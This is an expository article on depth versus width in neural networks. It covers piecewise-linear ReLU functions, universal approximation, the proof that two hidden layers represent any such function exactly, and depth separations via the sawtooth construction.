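# Depth efficiency in neural networks: what extra layers can do that extra width cannot, and whether trained models use it

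## What do depth, width and expressive power mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Adding layers makes a network deeper, and adding units to existing layers makes it wider. The expressive power of a network design is the range of functions it can compute as its weights and constants take all possible values. Research on depth efficiency examines how that range changes when extra units go into new layers instead of existing ones, and whether trained networks make use of the difference.

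### Counting layers and units

The plainest design is the feedforward network, in which each layer reads only the layer before it. For an input vector $x$ and $k$ hidden layers, it computes

$$h^{(0)}=x,\qquad h^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell)}\big)\ \text{ for } \ell=1,\dots,k,\qquad f(x)=W^{(k+1)}h^{(k)}+b^{(k+1)}.$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ hold the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Multiplying by a matrix and then adding a vector is an affine map. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function $\max(0,t)$, applied to each coordinate separately. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

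Without that kink, two layers would compute $W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, which equals $(W_2W_1)x+(W_2b_1+b_2)$, a single affine map. Any number of layers would likewise reduce to one affine map.

A hidden layer is an affine map followed by a ReLU. The last affine map has no ReLU after it, so it does not count as a hidden layer. Depth is the number of hidden layers, $k$. The width of a layer is its number of units, and the width of a network is the width of its widest hidden layer. Size is the total number of units in all hidden layers. For example, a network with hidden layers of four, three and four units has depth 3, width 4 and size 11.

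Authors define these words differently, so it is easy to misread a theorem by one layer. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) use "depth" for the number of hidden layers and "size" for the number of parameters. Most papers on exact representation give a network with $k$ hidden layers the depth $k+1$, including *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) and *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* by Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026). *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) also adds one, and includes the input dimension in the width. From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers, whatever the original paper calls it.

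It also matters whether we measure a network's size in units or parameters. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers, while doubling the number of layers only doubles it. Two networks with the same number of units can therefore have quite different numbers of parameters.

### Functions made of flat pieces

The absolute value shows how such a network works:

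$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For positive $x$ the first term equals $x$ and the second is zero; for negative $x$ only the second is nonzero. This is a network of depth 1, width 2 and size 2. Computing the larger of two numbers, $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, takes three units, because a feedforward network has no direct connection from input to output and must compute $x_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses this three-unit network to illustrate the definitions.

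A pair of ReLU units can carry any number forward through any number of layers. One unit holds the number's positive part and the other holds the size of its negative part, and ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged. A deeper network can therefore compute any function that a shallower one can, using a few units in each extra layer to carry the result forward.

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function, which is a continuous function that is affine on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces. A simple example is $|x|$, whose graph has two straight pieces that meet at zero. Each unit in the first hidden layer applies ReLU to an affine function of the input. This sets the function's negative values to zero and creates a fold where the function crosses zero, which is along a line for two-dimensional inputs and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Weighted sums of these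 folded functions are still piecewise linear. Each unit in the next layer applies ReLU to such a sum, and because the sum is affine within each piece, the unit adds at most one new fold there. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

The converse also holds, so ReLU networks compute exactly these functions and no others. In one variable the proof is a formula. Suppose $\psi$ has breakpoints $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_{K-1}$, with slope $s_0$ before the first of them and slope $s_j$ just after $\tau_j$. Then

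$$\psi(t)=\psi(\tau_1)+s_0(t-\tau_1)+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-\tau_j).$$

We start with the first straight line and, at each breakpoint, add a ReLU that changes the slope to that of the next line. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) calls this the classical hinge representation. For the absolute value it gives $-x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is another expression for the same function as the one above. Typically, many networks of different sizes and depths compute the same function. Depth is a property of the network, so "the depth a function needs" means the smallest depth of any network that computes it. Finding that smallest depth is much harder when there is more than one input variable.

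A linear region is a maximal connected part of the input space on which the network is a single affine function. The absolute value has two. The idea looks too simple to cause trouble, yet Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in common use, along with small errors in earlier papers that came from mixing them up. One of their examples is

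$$f(x,y)=\max(-y,\min(0,-x)),$$

which they compute with two hidden layers of three units each. The function is $0$ where $x\le 0$ and $y\ge 0$, it is $-x$ where $y\ge x>0$, and it is $-y$ everywhere else. That makes three linear regions. But the region with value $-y$ is not convex, so authors who insist on convex regions count four. Others count activation patterns, that is, the lists of which units are on and which are off. The network has seven of those, or five if one ignores the patterns that occur only along a half-line.

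Definitions that require each region to be connected can still give different counts. In another example from Stargalla and colleagues, the count is nine if regions are open sets and eight if they are closed, because a closed region can continue along a thin slice of its neighbour. An upper bound on the number of activation patterns is also an upper bound on the number of linear regions, since no definition gives a higher count. But a large number of patterns does not prove that the function has many pieces.

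The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the greatest rate at which its output can change with its input. Formally, it is the smallest $\rho$ such that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le\rho\,\|x-y\|$ for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$. For a continuous piecewise-linear function, it is the steepest slope on any region, so the constant for $|x|$ is 1.

### Universal approximation, and what it leaves out

A network represents a function exactly if the two agree at every point of the domain, and approximates it if they are close. A ReLU network can approximate $x^2$ very closely on an interval but cannot represent it exactly, because the network's graph is made of finitely many straight pieces. Closeness is commonly measured in two ways. Uniform error is the largest gap anywhere on the domain. Average squared error averages the squared gap, weighted by how likely each input is, so it can be small even if the network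 is badly wrong on rare inputs.

The universal approximation theorem concerns uniform error. Take any continuous function $g$ on a closed and bounded set $K$ in $d$ dimensions, and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$. Then there are a width $m$ and parameters $a_j,w_j,b_j$ such that

$$\Big|\,g(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in K.$$

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as we like, provided the layer is wide enough. Cybenko, Hornik, Funahashi and others proved the first versions of this result in the late 1980s. In 1993 Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken showed that any continuous function except a polynomial can take the place of ReLU. Polynomials fail because if every unit outputs a polynomial of degree five, for example, their sum has degree at most five, however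 many units there are.

For ReLU, the proof starts with one variable. We divide the interval into small steps, join the values of $g$ at the division points with straight lines, and use the hinge formula to write the resulting zigzag as a hidden layer. In several variables, we apply such a one-variable network to a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. This still takes only one hidden layer, because the first affine map absorbs the weighted sum. So one hidden layer can approximate $(w\cdot x)^p$ for every direction $w$ and every power $p$. Sums of such powers produce all polynomials. For instance, the product $x_1x_2$ is $\tfrac14\big((x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big)$. By a classical theorem of Weierstrass, polynomials approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded set. Boundedness matters because a network that approximates $x^2$ on an interval continues in a straight line outside it, while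 the parabola curves away.

The theorem gives no value for $m$, so it doesn't show that depth is unnecessary. The obvious constructions can require a very large $m$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts the grid cells needed to approximate a target with Lipschitz constant $\rho$ on the unit cube. On the unit interval, about $\rho/\varepsilon$ cells keep the error below $\varepsilon$. In $d$ dimensions, the same method needs about $(\rho/\varepsilon)^d$ cells, with separate units to handle each. With $\rho=1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, that is ten cells for one input variable and ten billion for ten. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image has 784 input variables, so it needs $10^{784}$ cells.

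Such a figure is only the number of units that one construction uses, so it does not show that the target needs that many. Zhao points out that far fewer units are unlikely to be enough for an arbitrary continuous function, because the function may vary independently in every cell. But the functions that people want networks to compute are seldom arbitrary, and when a function has some structure, a second or third layer may reduce the number of units needed. This has been proved for certain functions, and such a proof is called a depth separation.

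Counting units makes sense only once the nonlinear function is fixed. Petersen and Zech present a continuous function $\sigma$ with which a single unit, $\sigma(wx+b)$, can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as one likes. To construct $\sigma$, they list all polynomials with rational coefficients and lay their graphs end to end along the number line, so the weights only have to select the right polynomial. No practical algorithm can find those weights efficiently. ReLU doesn't store other functions in this way, which is one reason theorists like to use it when counting units.

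### Residual connections and the transformer

Since ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2016, most large networks have used residual connections instead of the plain feedforward formula. A layer computes an update and adds it to its own input, so that $h_{l+1}=h_l+F_l(h_l)$.

The transformer, the architecture of today's language models, relies on the same device. It splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector for each. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer as four equations:

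$$a_l=\mathrm{SelfAttention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)),\qquad \hat h_l=h_l+a_l,$$
$$m_l=\mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)),\qquad h_{l+1}=\hat h_l+m_l.$$

Self-attention moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the other tokens and itself. The MLP is a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Norm rescales a vector to a standard magnitude before it enters attention or the MLP. Placing Norm there is called pre-layer normalization, which *DepthBench* (2026) describes as the predominant choice in modern language models.

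Following the additions from the bottom of the model to the top gives

$$h_L=h_0+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(a_l+m_l),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, its embedding. This running sum is the residual stream, a term that *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) traces to Elhage and colleagues (2021). The model normalizes the final sum and reads its prediction from it. The width of a transformer usually means the length of the vector $h_l$.

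Although the layers' outputs are added together, the layers can depend on one another, because each takes as input the total built up by all earlier layers and can compute something new from their results. A layer can also do almost nothing. If its output is close to zero, the stream stays almost unchanged and later layers can still use it, whereas in a plain feedforward network a layer that outputs zeros wipes out the signal for every layer above it. The number of layers in a transformer is therefore an upper limit on how many successive steps it takes, and the actual number has to be measured.

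A transformer "layer" normally means an attention block and an MLP together, but *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) counts each as a separate layer, which doubles the layer count. The paper also describes large models from 2026 that no longer simply sum layer outputs. In some, each layer takes a learned weighted average of all earlier outputs, while others maintain several parallel streams. Because attention and normalization are not piecewise linear, theorems about ReLU networks do not apply directly to transformers.

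### Three questions about depth

"Depth helps" can mean that a deep network computes something no shallow one can, that it computes the same thing with fewer units, or that it is easier to train. Brunck and colleagues distinguish these claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Training starts from some initial setting of the parameters, usually random, and changes them step by step in whatever direction lowers the error on a set of examples. This process may not find a good setting even if one exists. Petersen and Zech give a small example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which has two hidden layers of one unit each. With $b=1$, it computes a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. With $b=-1$, it outputs zero for every input, and small changes to $b$ don't affect the output. Training that starts at $b=-1$ therefore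 has no basis for moving $b$ in either direction, and it doesn't reach the ramp even though the network can express it.

The network size required for a target function is the size of the smallest network of a given depth that approximates it within a given error, whether or not training would find that network. Universal approximation guarantees that this size is finite, so the main question is how fast it grows with the input dimension or the required accuracy. A lower bound on the size is a strong result because it holds however the network is trained. An upper bound is weaker because, even if a network of that size exists, training may never find it.

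Representability also puts no limit on the number of units. A function is representable at a given depth if some network of that depth equals it at every point. Universal approximation doesn't settle whether a function is representable, because ever wider networks can approach a function without any of them equaling it. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) makes the same distinction between closeness on a bounded set and equality on the whole domain. Brunck and colleagues regard representability as perhaps the simplest question about depth, but for ReLU networks it stayed open until October 2026.

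## With unlimited width, can a shallow network compute everything a deep one can?

With unlimited width, a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute everything a deeper one can. Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise-linear function, and in October 2026 Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute any such function exactly, in any number of variables. Most of the work that led to the theorem concerned a single function, the maximum of $n$ numbers.

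### Why the maximum decides the question

One hidden layer finds the larger of two numbers, because $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. Four numbers take a small tournament:

$$\max(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=\max\big(\max(x_1,x_2),\,\max(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

The first hidden layer computes the two inner maxima and the second compares them. Each of the three comparisons takes three units, for a total of nine. Each further layer doubles how many numbers the network can compare, so $n$ numbers take $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up.

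In 2005 Wang and Sun showed that every continuous piecewise-linear function $f$ of $n$ variables is a finite sum

$$f(x)=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\max\big(A_i(x)\big),\qquad \sigma_i=\pm1,$$

in which each affine map $A_i$ turns the $n$ variables into $n+1$ numbers. In one variable this is essentially the hinge formula, since a ReLU is the maximum of two affine functions. A network can compute all the terms side by side. The maps $A_i$ merge into its first affine map and the signs into its last, so $f$ needs no more hidden layers than the maximum of $n+1$ numbers does. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee concluded that $\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$ hidden layers are enough for any function of $n$ variables. For an image with 784 pixels, that is ten.

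The maximum is also a worst case. Because $\max(x_0,\dots,x_n)=x_0+\max(0,\,x_1-x_0,\dots,x_n-x_0)$, the maximum of $n+1$ numbers is $x_0$ plus a function of $n$ differences, so some function of $n$ variables needs at least as much depth as the maximum does.

A network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers exactly, however wide it is. If one of the numbers is zero, the maximum is $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$, whose graph has three flat pieces that meet in folds along three rays from the origin. For example, there is a fold along the line $x_1=x_2$ where both numbers are positive, but none where both are negative, because there the maximum is zero. A first-layer unit folds along a whole line, and the change of slope is the same everywhere on that line. Units that share a line can cancel one another's folds, but only along the whole line, so no sum of such units has a fold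 that stops partway.

Mukherjee and Basu published a proof of this in 2017. In *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, Safran (2026) found that their proof overlooked the units whose folds cancel, and gave a proof that handles them.

### The conjecture that depth must grow

That left a wide gap between two hidden layers and a number that grows with the logarithm of $n$. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that the tournament is optimal, so that the maximum of $n$ numbers needs $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ hidden layers at any width. Five numbers, for example, would need three. The conjecture was plausible because a ReLU layer only compares things in pairs, and it is hard to see how pairwise comparisons could eliminate more than half of the candidates in each layer.

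Several groups proved it for restricted networks. In 2023, Haase, Hertrich and Loho used volumes to prove it for integer weights. In a maximum of linear functions, the coefficients of each function can be treated as a point. The convex hull of these points is a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. For $\max(0,x_1,\dots,x_n)$ it is a simplex, which is a triangle when $n=2$ and a tetrahedron when $n=3$. Volume is scaled so that this simplex has volume 1 for every $n$. If a network with $k$ hidden layers and integer weights computes a maximum whose polytope has corners with integer coordinates, then every face of dimension $2^k$ or more has even volume. The simplex of dimension $2^k$ has volume 1, so $k$ hidden layers with integer weights cannot compute the maximum of $2^k+1$ numbers.

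This argument does not work directly when the weights are decimal fractions. Multiplying them by a power of ten makes them integers but also enlarges the simplex, so that its volume becomes a power of ten. That volume is even, so there is no contradiction. However, no power of ten is divisible by 3. In *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks with Bounded Depth*, Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025) replaced divisibility by 2 with divisibility by any prime $p$. They proved that if the weights have the form $z/N^t$, with $z$ and $t$ integers and $N$ fixed, and $p$ does not divide $N$, then computing the maximum of $n$ numbers requires at least $\lceil\log_p n\rceil$ hidden layers. For decimal fractions, $N = 10$ and we can take $p = 3$, which gives a bound of $\lceil\log_3 n\rceil$.

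Other special cases restricted the signs of the weights or where the network's slope may change. Valerdi proved the conjecture for input-convex networks, in which the weights after the first layer cannot be negative. These networks cannot subtract one intermediate result from another, and however many layers they have, some function of four variables needs more. But nobody found a function that an unrestricted network could not compute with two hidden layers.

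### Five numbers, then twelve

The conjecture fell at the first case it left open. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers:

$$\max(a,b,c,d,e)=\tfrac12\big(P_a+P_b+P_c+P_d+Q\big)-\tfrac12\big(R_{ac}+R_{ad}+R_{bc}+R_{bd}\big).$$

The formula treats $a,b$ as one pair and $c,d$ as another. Its terms are

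$$P_a=\max\{2e,\;a+b,\;\max(a,c)+\max(a,d)\},$$
$$Q=\max\{2e,\;a+b,\;c+d\},\qquad R_{ac}=\max\{2e,\;a+c,\;a+b,\;c+d\},$$

and $P_b$, $P_c$ and $P_d$ are the same as $P_a$ with $b$, $c$ or $d$ in the role of $a$. The other three $R$ terms have $a+d$, $b+c$ or $b+d$ in place of $a+c$. Each term needs only two hidden layers. For $P_a$, the first layer computes $\max(2e,a+b)$, $\max(a,c)$ and $\max(a,d)$, and the second compares the first of these with the sum of the other two.

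With the inputs $5,1,2,3,0$, the positive terms are $10,6,7,8,6$ and the negative ones are $7,8,6,6$. Everything cancels except the 10, and half of that is 5, the maximum. The same thing happens whenever $a$ is the largest, because $P_a$ equals $2a$ and the other four positive terms equal the four negative ones. By symmetry, the same holds for $b$, $c$ and $d$. If $e$ is the largest, all nine terms equal $2e$, so five of them minus four leaves $2e$, and half of that is $e$. The tournament's bottleneck was therefore that it makes no real use of a network's ability to subtract, not that it compares numbers in pairs.

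By applying the idea repeatedly, Bakaev and colleagues showed that $k+1$ hidden layers can compute the maximum of $3^k+2$ numbers. For the 784-pixel image, this reduced the number of hidden layers from ten to eight. They did not determine how many hidden layers the maximum of six numbers needs.

Computers took over from there. In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, Kilian Rueß and nine co-authors looked for formulas built from blocks of the form

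$$\max\Big\{\sum_{r=1}^{k}\max(x_{a_r},x_{b_r}),\ \sum_{r=1}^{k}\max(x_{c_r},x_{d_r})\Big\}.$$

A block like this takes two hidden layers, and so does any weighted sum of blocks. The hard part is finding weights that make the sum equal the maximum everywhere. The maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so they averaged each block over all orderings and then checked only inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs, every inner maximum is one of the coordinates. This leaves a finite system of linear equations, which require all the folds to cancel and the remainder to equal the largest coordinate.

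They solved these systems in exact arithmetic for up to twelve numbers. The system for twelve had about 12.3 million candidate blocks, treating blocks that differ only by relabelling as the same, and 1.5 million possible folds to cancel. The solution uses 16,536 of the blocks. They lacked the computing resources to try thirteen numbers, but saw no sign that the pattern would stop. By nesting the twelve-number network, they lowered the general bound to $\lceil\log_6(n/2)\rceil+1$ hidden layers for $n$ numbers, or five for the 784-pixel image. They conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough.

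Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different formulas for five to eight numbers. Such formulas can be checked, but they give little idea of why they work. The formula for six numbers by Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, is an exception. It places the inputs at the corners of a hexagon and uses the symmetry to organize the cancellations. It also came from a computer search, but a reader can verify it on paper.

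### How the collapse proof works

Brunck and colleagues turned the problem into one about building polytopes. Each polytope $P$ has a function $h_P(x)=\max_{p\in P}\,p\cdot x$, and a network's operations on these functions correspond to operations on the polytopes. Adding two functions corresponds to taking the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, which is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Taking the maximum of two functions corresponds to taking the convex hull of the polytopes' union.

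The function $\max(a\cdot x,\,b\cdot x)$ therefore corresponds to the line segment from $a$ to $b$. One hidden layer can add such functions, which gives sums of segments, such as parallelograms and parallelepipeds. A second hidden layer can take convex hulls of pairs of these sums, and the last affine map adds and subtracts the results. The maximum of $n$ numbers corresponds to an $(n-1)$-dimensional simplex with $n$ corners, so the task is to build that simplex.

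The building block is a pyramid with a parallelepiped as its base, which Brunck and colleagues call a paramid. If the apex is $\gamma$ and the base is the sum of the segments from $a_i$ to $b_i$, the function is

$$\max\Big(\gamma\cdot x,\ \sum_i\max(a_i\cdot x,\,b_i\cdot x)\Big),$$

which visibly takes two hidden layers.

Cutting a polytope into pieces costs no depth. If $A$ and $B$ are polytopes whose union is convex, then

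$$h_{A\cup B}=h_A+h_B-h_{A\cap B}.$$

At each $x$, the left side is the larger of $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$, and $h_{A\cap B}(x)$ is the smaller. A longer formula of the same type handles any number of pieces. The last affine map does the adding and subtracting, so if two hidden layers can compute $h$ for every piece and every overlap, they can also compute it for the whole polytope. The five-number formula comes from cutting a four-dimensional simplex into four pieces. The terms $P_a$ to $P_d$ belong to the pieces, and the other five terms belong to the faces where the pieces meet.

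Overlaps have lower dimension than the pieces, which allows a proof by induction. Suppose two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of $n-1$ numbers. By the theorem of Wang and Sun, they are then enough for the function of any polytope of dimension $n-2$ or less. To get from $n-1$ numbers to $n$, we only need to build the simplex out of pyramids, and we can ignore any lower-dimensional error.

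To do this, Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex by a factor of $n$, centre it at the origin and cut it wherever a coordinate changes sign. For three numbers the simplex is a triangle, and the cuts divide the tripled triangle into three parallelograms at its corners and three triangles of the original size that meet at the centre. In general, $n$ of the pieces have exactly one negative coordinate, and each of these is a copy of the original simplex. Every other piece is a Minkowski sum of simplices of lower dimension, so the induction covers it.

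Next they write down $n!\,2^{n-2}$ heavily overlapping paramids, each with a plus or minus sign. At a typical point of the enlarged simplex with $s$ positive coordinates, the signs of the paramids containing it add up to $(-1)^{s-1}s!\,(n-1-s)!$, whichever coordinates are positive. The paramids therefore add up to a weighted sum of the pieces. Setting aside the pieces covered by the induction leaves only the $n$ copies of the simplex, each with weight $(n-1)!$ apart from a sign. Together they make $n!$ copies, and dividing by $n!$ gives the maximum.

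The paper gives a second, more abstract proof using homological algebra, the theory of how shapes fit together along their boundaries. Up to lower-dimensional terms, a polytope is determined by its boundary. The faces of a simplex are smaller simplices, which the induction has already built from paramids, and the proof shows that more paramids can always fill the resulting boundary.

AI models contributed substantially to both proofs. For the combinatorial proof, the human authors planned to cut the simplex into pyramids and handle the overlaps by induction. Claude Opus 5.5 did calculations in small dimensions, spotted patterns in the solutions and proposed the constructions behind the two main lemmas. A few months earlier, Rueß and co-authors had tried language models on their computed solutions for up to twelve numbers and got nothing useful. For the abstract proof, the authors planned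 the overall strategy, and ChatGPT models supplied most of the argument that the boundaries can be filled. With little human help, Claude Code then translated the combinatorial proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The authors checked that the Lean definitions and statements matched the intended mathematics.

In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Brunck and colleagues list two concurrent proofs, one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar and one by Zimmermann (2026). Zimmermann describes the second proof as inspired by theirs and as a simplification of their construction for the maximum. It came out of a proof search in Lean with AI tools.

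### What exactness costs in width and precision

The theorem shows that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can represent any function a deeper one can, if it is wide enough. It doesn't guarantee that the two-layer network has a practical size, and most known constructions are enormous. According to Zimmermann, applying the recursive construction directly to $n$ numbers gives a second hidden layer of width $2^{\Theta(n^2)}$. Zimmermann's own construction, the Caterpillar Net, has a first layer of $\binom n2+n+1$ units and reduces the width of the second to $2^{O(n\log n)}$. It is named for the tree diagrams that describe its units, each with a central path and leaves attached.

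For six numbers, Zimmermann's formula gives widths of 22 and 315,872. The hexagon formula of Myrisiotis needs 17 and 41, so general constructions can be far wider than necessary. A tournament uses even fewer units when there are many numbers. For 1,024 numbers, it takes ten hidden layers and 3,069 units in total.

Lower bounds are much smaller than these widths. Safran proved that two hidden layers need a width of roughly $n^2/8$ to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers exactly, even if the inputs are confined to the interval from 0 to 1. With $k$ hidden layers the bound is

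$$0.1\,n^{\,1+1/(2^{k-1}-1)},$$

for $k$ from 2 up to about $\log_2\log_2 n$. The exponent falls from 2 at two hidden layers to $4/3$ at three and $8/7$ at four.

The proof relies on the fact that the maximum has a fold for every pair of inputs, at the points where the two are tied for largest. If the first hidden layer is too narrow to account for all the pairs, a theorem about graphs guarantees a group of inputs whose pairwise folds are all missing from that layer. When every other input is extremely negative, the first-layer units no longer switch on or off as the group varies, so the layer acts as an affine map and can be merged into the next one. The remaining layers must then compute the maximum of the group on their own. In a network with two hidden layers, a single hidden layer would have to compute the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

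The lower bound is quadratic and the construction is exponential, so it isn't known how wide the second layer has to be to compute the maximum. For some other functions, two hidden layers provably need exponential width.

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring equality at every point. Averkov and colleagues report that Safran, Reichman and Valiant showed in 2024 that two hidden layers of width $n(n+1)$ can approximate the maximum with arbitrarily small average squared error, though a smaller error requires larger weights. Those networks have integer weights, and no network with integer weights and two hidden layers can compute the exact maximum of more than four numbers.

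The exact constructions also need unusual fractions. Averkov and colleagues show that two hidden layers can handle at most $p^2$ numbers if the prime $p$ does not divide $N$. A two-layer network for $n$ numbers therefore needs denominators divisible by every prime below $\sqrt n$, which take about $\sqrt n$ bits to write down. The division by $n!$ in the combinatorial proof meets this requirement. Brunck and colleagues show that the number of bits per weight grows only polynomially with $n$.

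Computers normally store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of two. Because 3 does not divide these denominators, the old lower bound still holds for such weights, and two hidden layers cannot compute the exact maximum of ten numbers. The networks of Bakaev and colleagues use only binary fractions, so the required depth is known to within one layer. For a thousand numbers, a network with binary-fraction weights needs seven or eight hidden layers, compared with ten for the tournament and two if any fraction is allowed. The reduction to two layers depends on weights that standard number formats have to round, and a rounded network only approximates the maximum.

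A general function may require a larger network still, because the formula of Wang and Sun may contain many maxima. The best bound that Bakaev and colleagues cite is of order $p^{\,n+1}$ terms, where $p$ is now the number of different affine functions among the pieces of $f$. Each term needs its own copy of the two-layer network for the maximum of $n+1$ numbers, so the size of the flattened network depends heavily on how many pieces the deep network had.

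## How does stacking layers multiply the number of linear pieces?

A deep ReLU network can have exponentially more linear pieces than units. Each hidden layer can fold its input space, mapping several regions onto the same region of its output space. Whatever the later layers compute on that shared region is then repeated in each of the original regions, much as one cut through folded paper leaves several holes in the sheet.

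### Folding an interval in half

The standard example is the tent map on the interval from 0 to 1,

$$g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big).$$

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes to 1. It folds the interval at its midpoint and stretches the result back to full length. The points $x$ and $1-x$ land in the same place, so 0.3 and 0.7 both go to 0.6.

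As $x$ moves from 0 to ½, $g(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so for any function $h$ on that interval, $h(g(x))$ traces a copy of $h$ at half the width. As $x$ moves from ½ to 1, $g(x)$ falls back to 0, and $h(g(x))$ traces the mirror image of that copy. If $h$ is $g$ itself, the result is two tents with four straight pieces in total. Each further application of $g$ doubles the number of pieces, so the $k$-fold composition $g^k$ is a sawtooth with $2^k$ pieces and slopes of $\pm2^k$.

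Computing $g$ once takes one hidden layer of two units, because the next affine map can do the multiplying and subtracting. The sawtooth $g^k$ therefore needs $k$ hidden layers and $2k$ units. A network with a single hidden layer of $w$ units computes a function with at most $w+1$ pieces, since each unit contributes at most one breakpoint. For $k=20$, the deep network produces 1,048,576 pieces with 40 units, and a network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,048,575 units to produce as many.

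Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, uses a lemma to explain the difference between width and depth. Widening a layer adds functions together, while adding a layer composes them. If two functions of one variable have $s$ and $t$ linear pieces, their sum has at most $s+t$, because every breakpoint of the sum comes from one of the two. Their composition can have $st$, because the values of each piece of the inner function can cover all the breakpoints of the outer one.

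The same reasoning limits the number of pieces in any network with one input. Each unit in a new layer adds at most one breakpoint to each existing piece, so a layer of $n$ units cuts each piece into at most $n+1$. Layers of $n_1,\dots,n_L$ units therefore give at most $(n_1+1)\cdots(n_L+1)$ pieces. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this is the exact maximum if every layer has at least three units.

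A layer of 32 units can fold the interval into 32 equal strips, which is the same as applying the tent map five times. Four such layers therefore compute exactly the same sawtooth as twenty layers of two units.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

Most of the saving comes from adding the second layer, and going from ten layers to twenty saves some weights but no units. In general, a network with $w$ units per layer needs at least $k/\log_2(w+1)$ layers to produce $2^k$ pieces. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) states that a network with far fewer than $k/\log k$ layers cannot even approximate the sawtooth if its width grows only polynomially with $k$.

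### From missing pieces to approximation error

A shallow network with too few pieces cannot match the sawtooth exactly, but it might still approximate it closely. To rule this out, Telgarsky counted how often each function crosses ½.

The sawtooth $g^n$ crosses it $2^n$ times. Between neighbouring crossings, its graph and the line at ½ enclose a small triangle, alternately above and below the line. Each triangle has height ½ and width $2^{-n}$, so its area is $2^{-n}/4$. Suppose another function stays on one side of ½ over a stretch that contains many triangles. Every other triangle is then on the wrong side, and the gap between the two functions there is at least the area of that triangle. A function with far fewer crossings than the sawtooth misses about half of the triangles in this way, so its average error is at least about

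$$\tfrac12\cdot2^n\cdot\frac{2^{-n}}{4}=\tfrac18.$$

The constant function ½ has an average error of ¼, so such a network can at best halve that error.

A linear piece crosses ½ at most once, so a network with few pieces has few crossings. Combining the two counts gives a depth separation. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) proved that for every whole number $k\ge1$ and any number of input dimensions, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can approximate with an average absolute error below $1/64$ over the unit cube. The deeper network applies the tent map $k^3+4$ times to the first coordinate and ignores the others.

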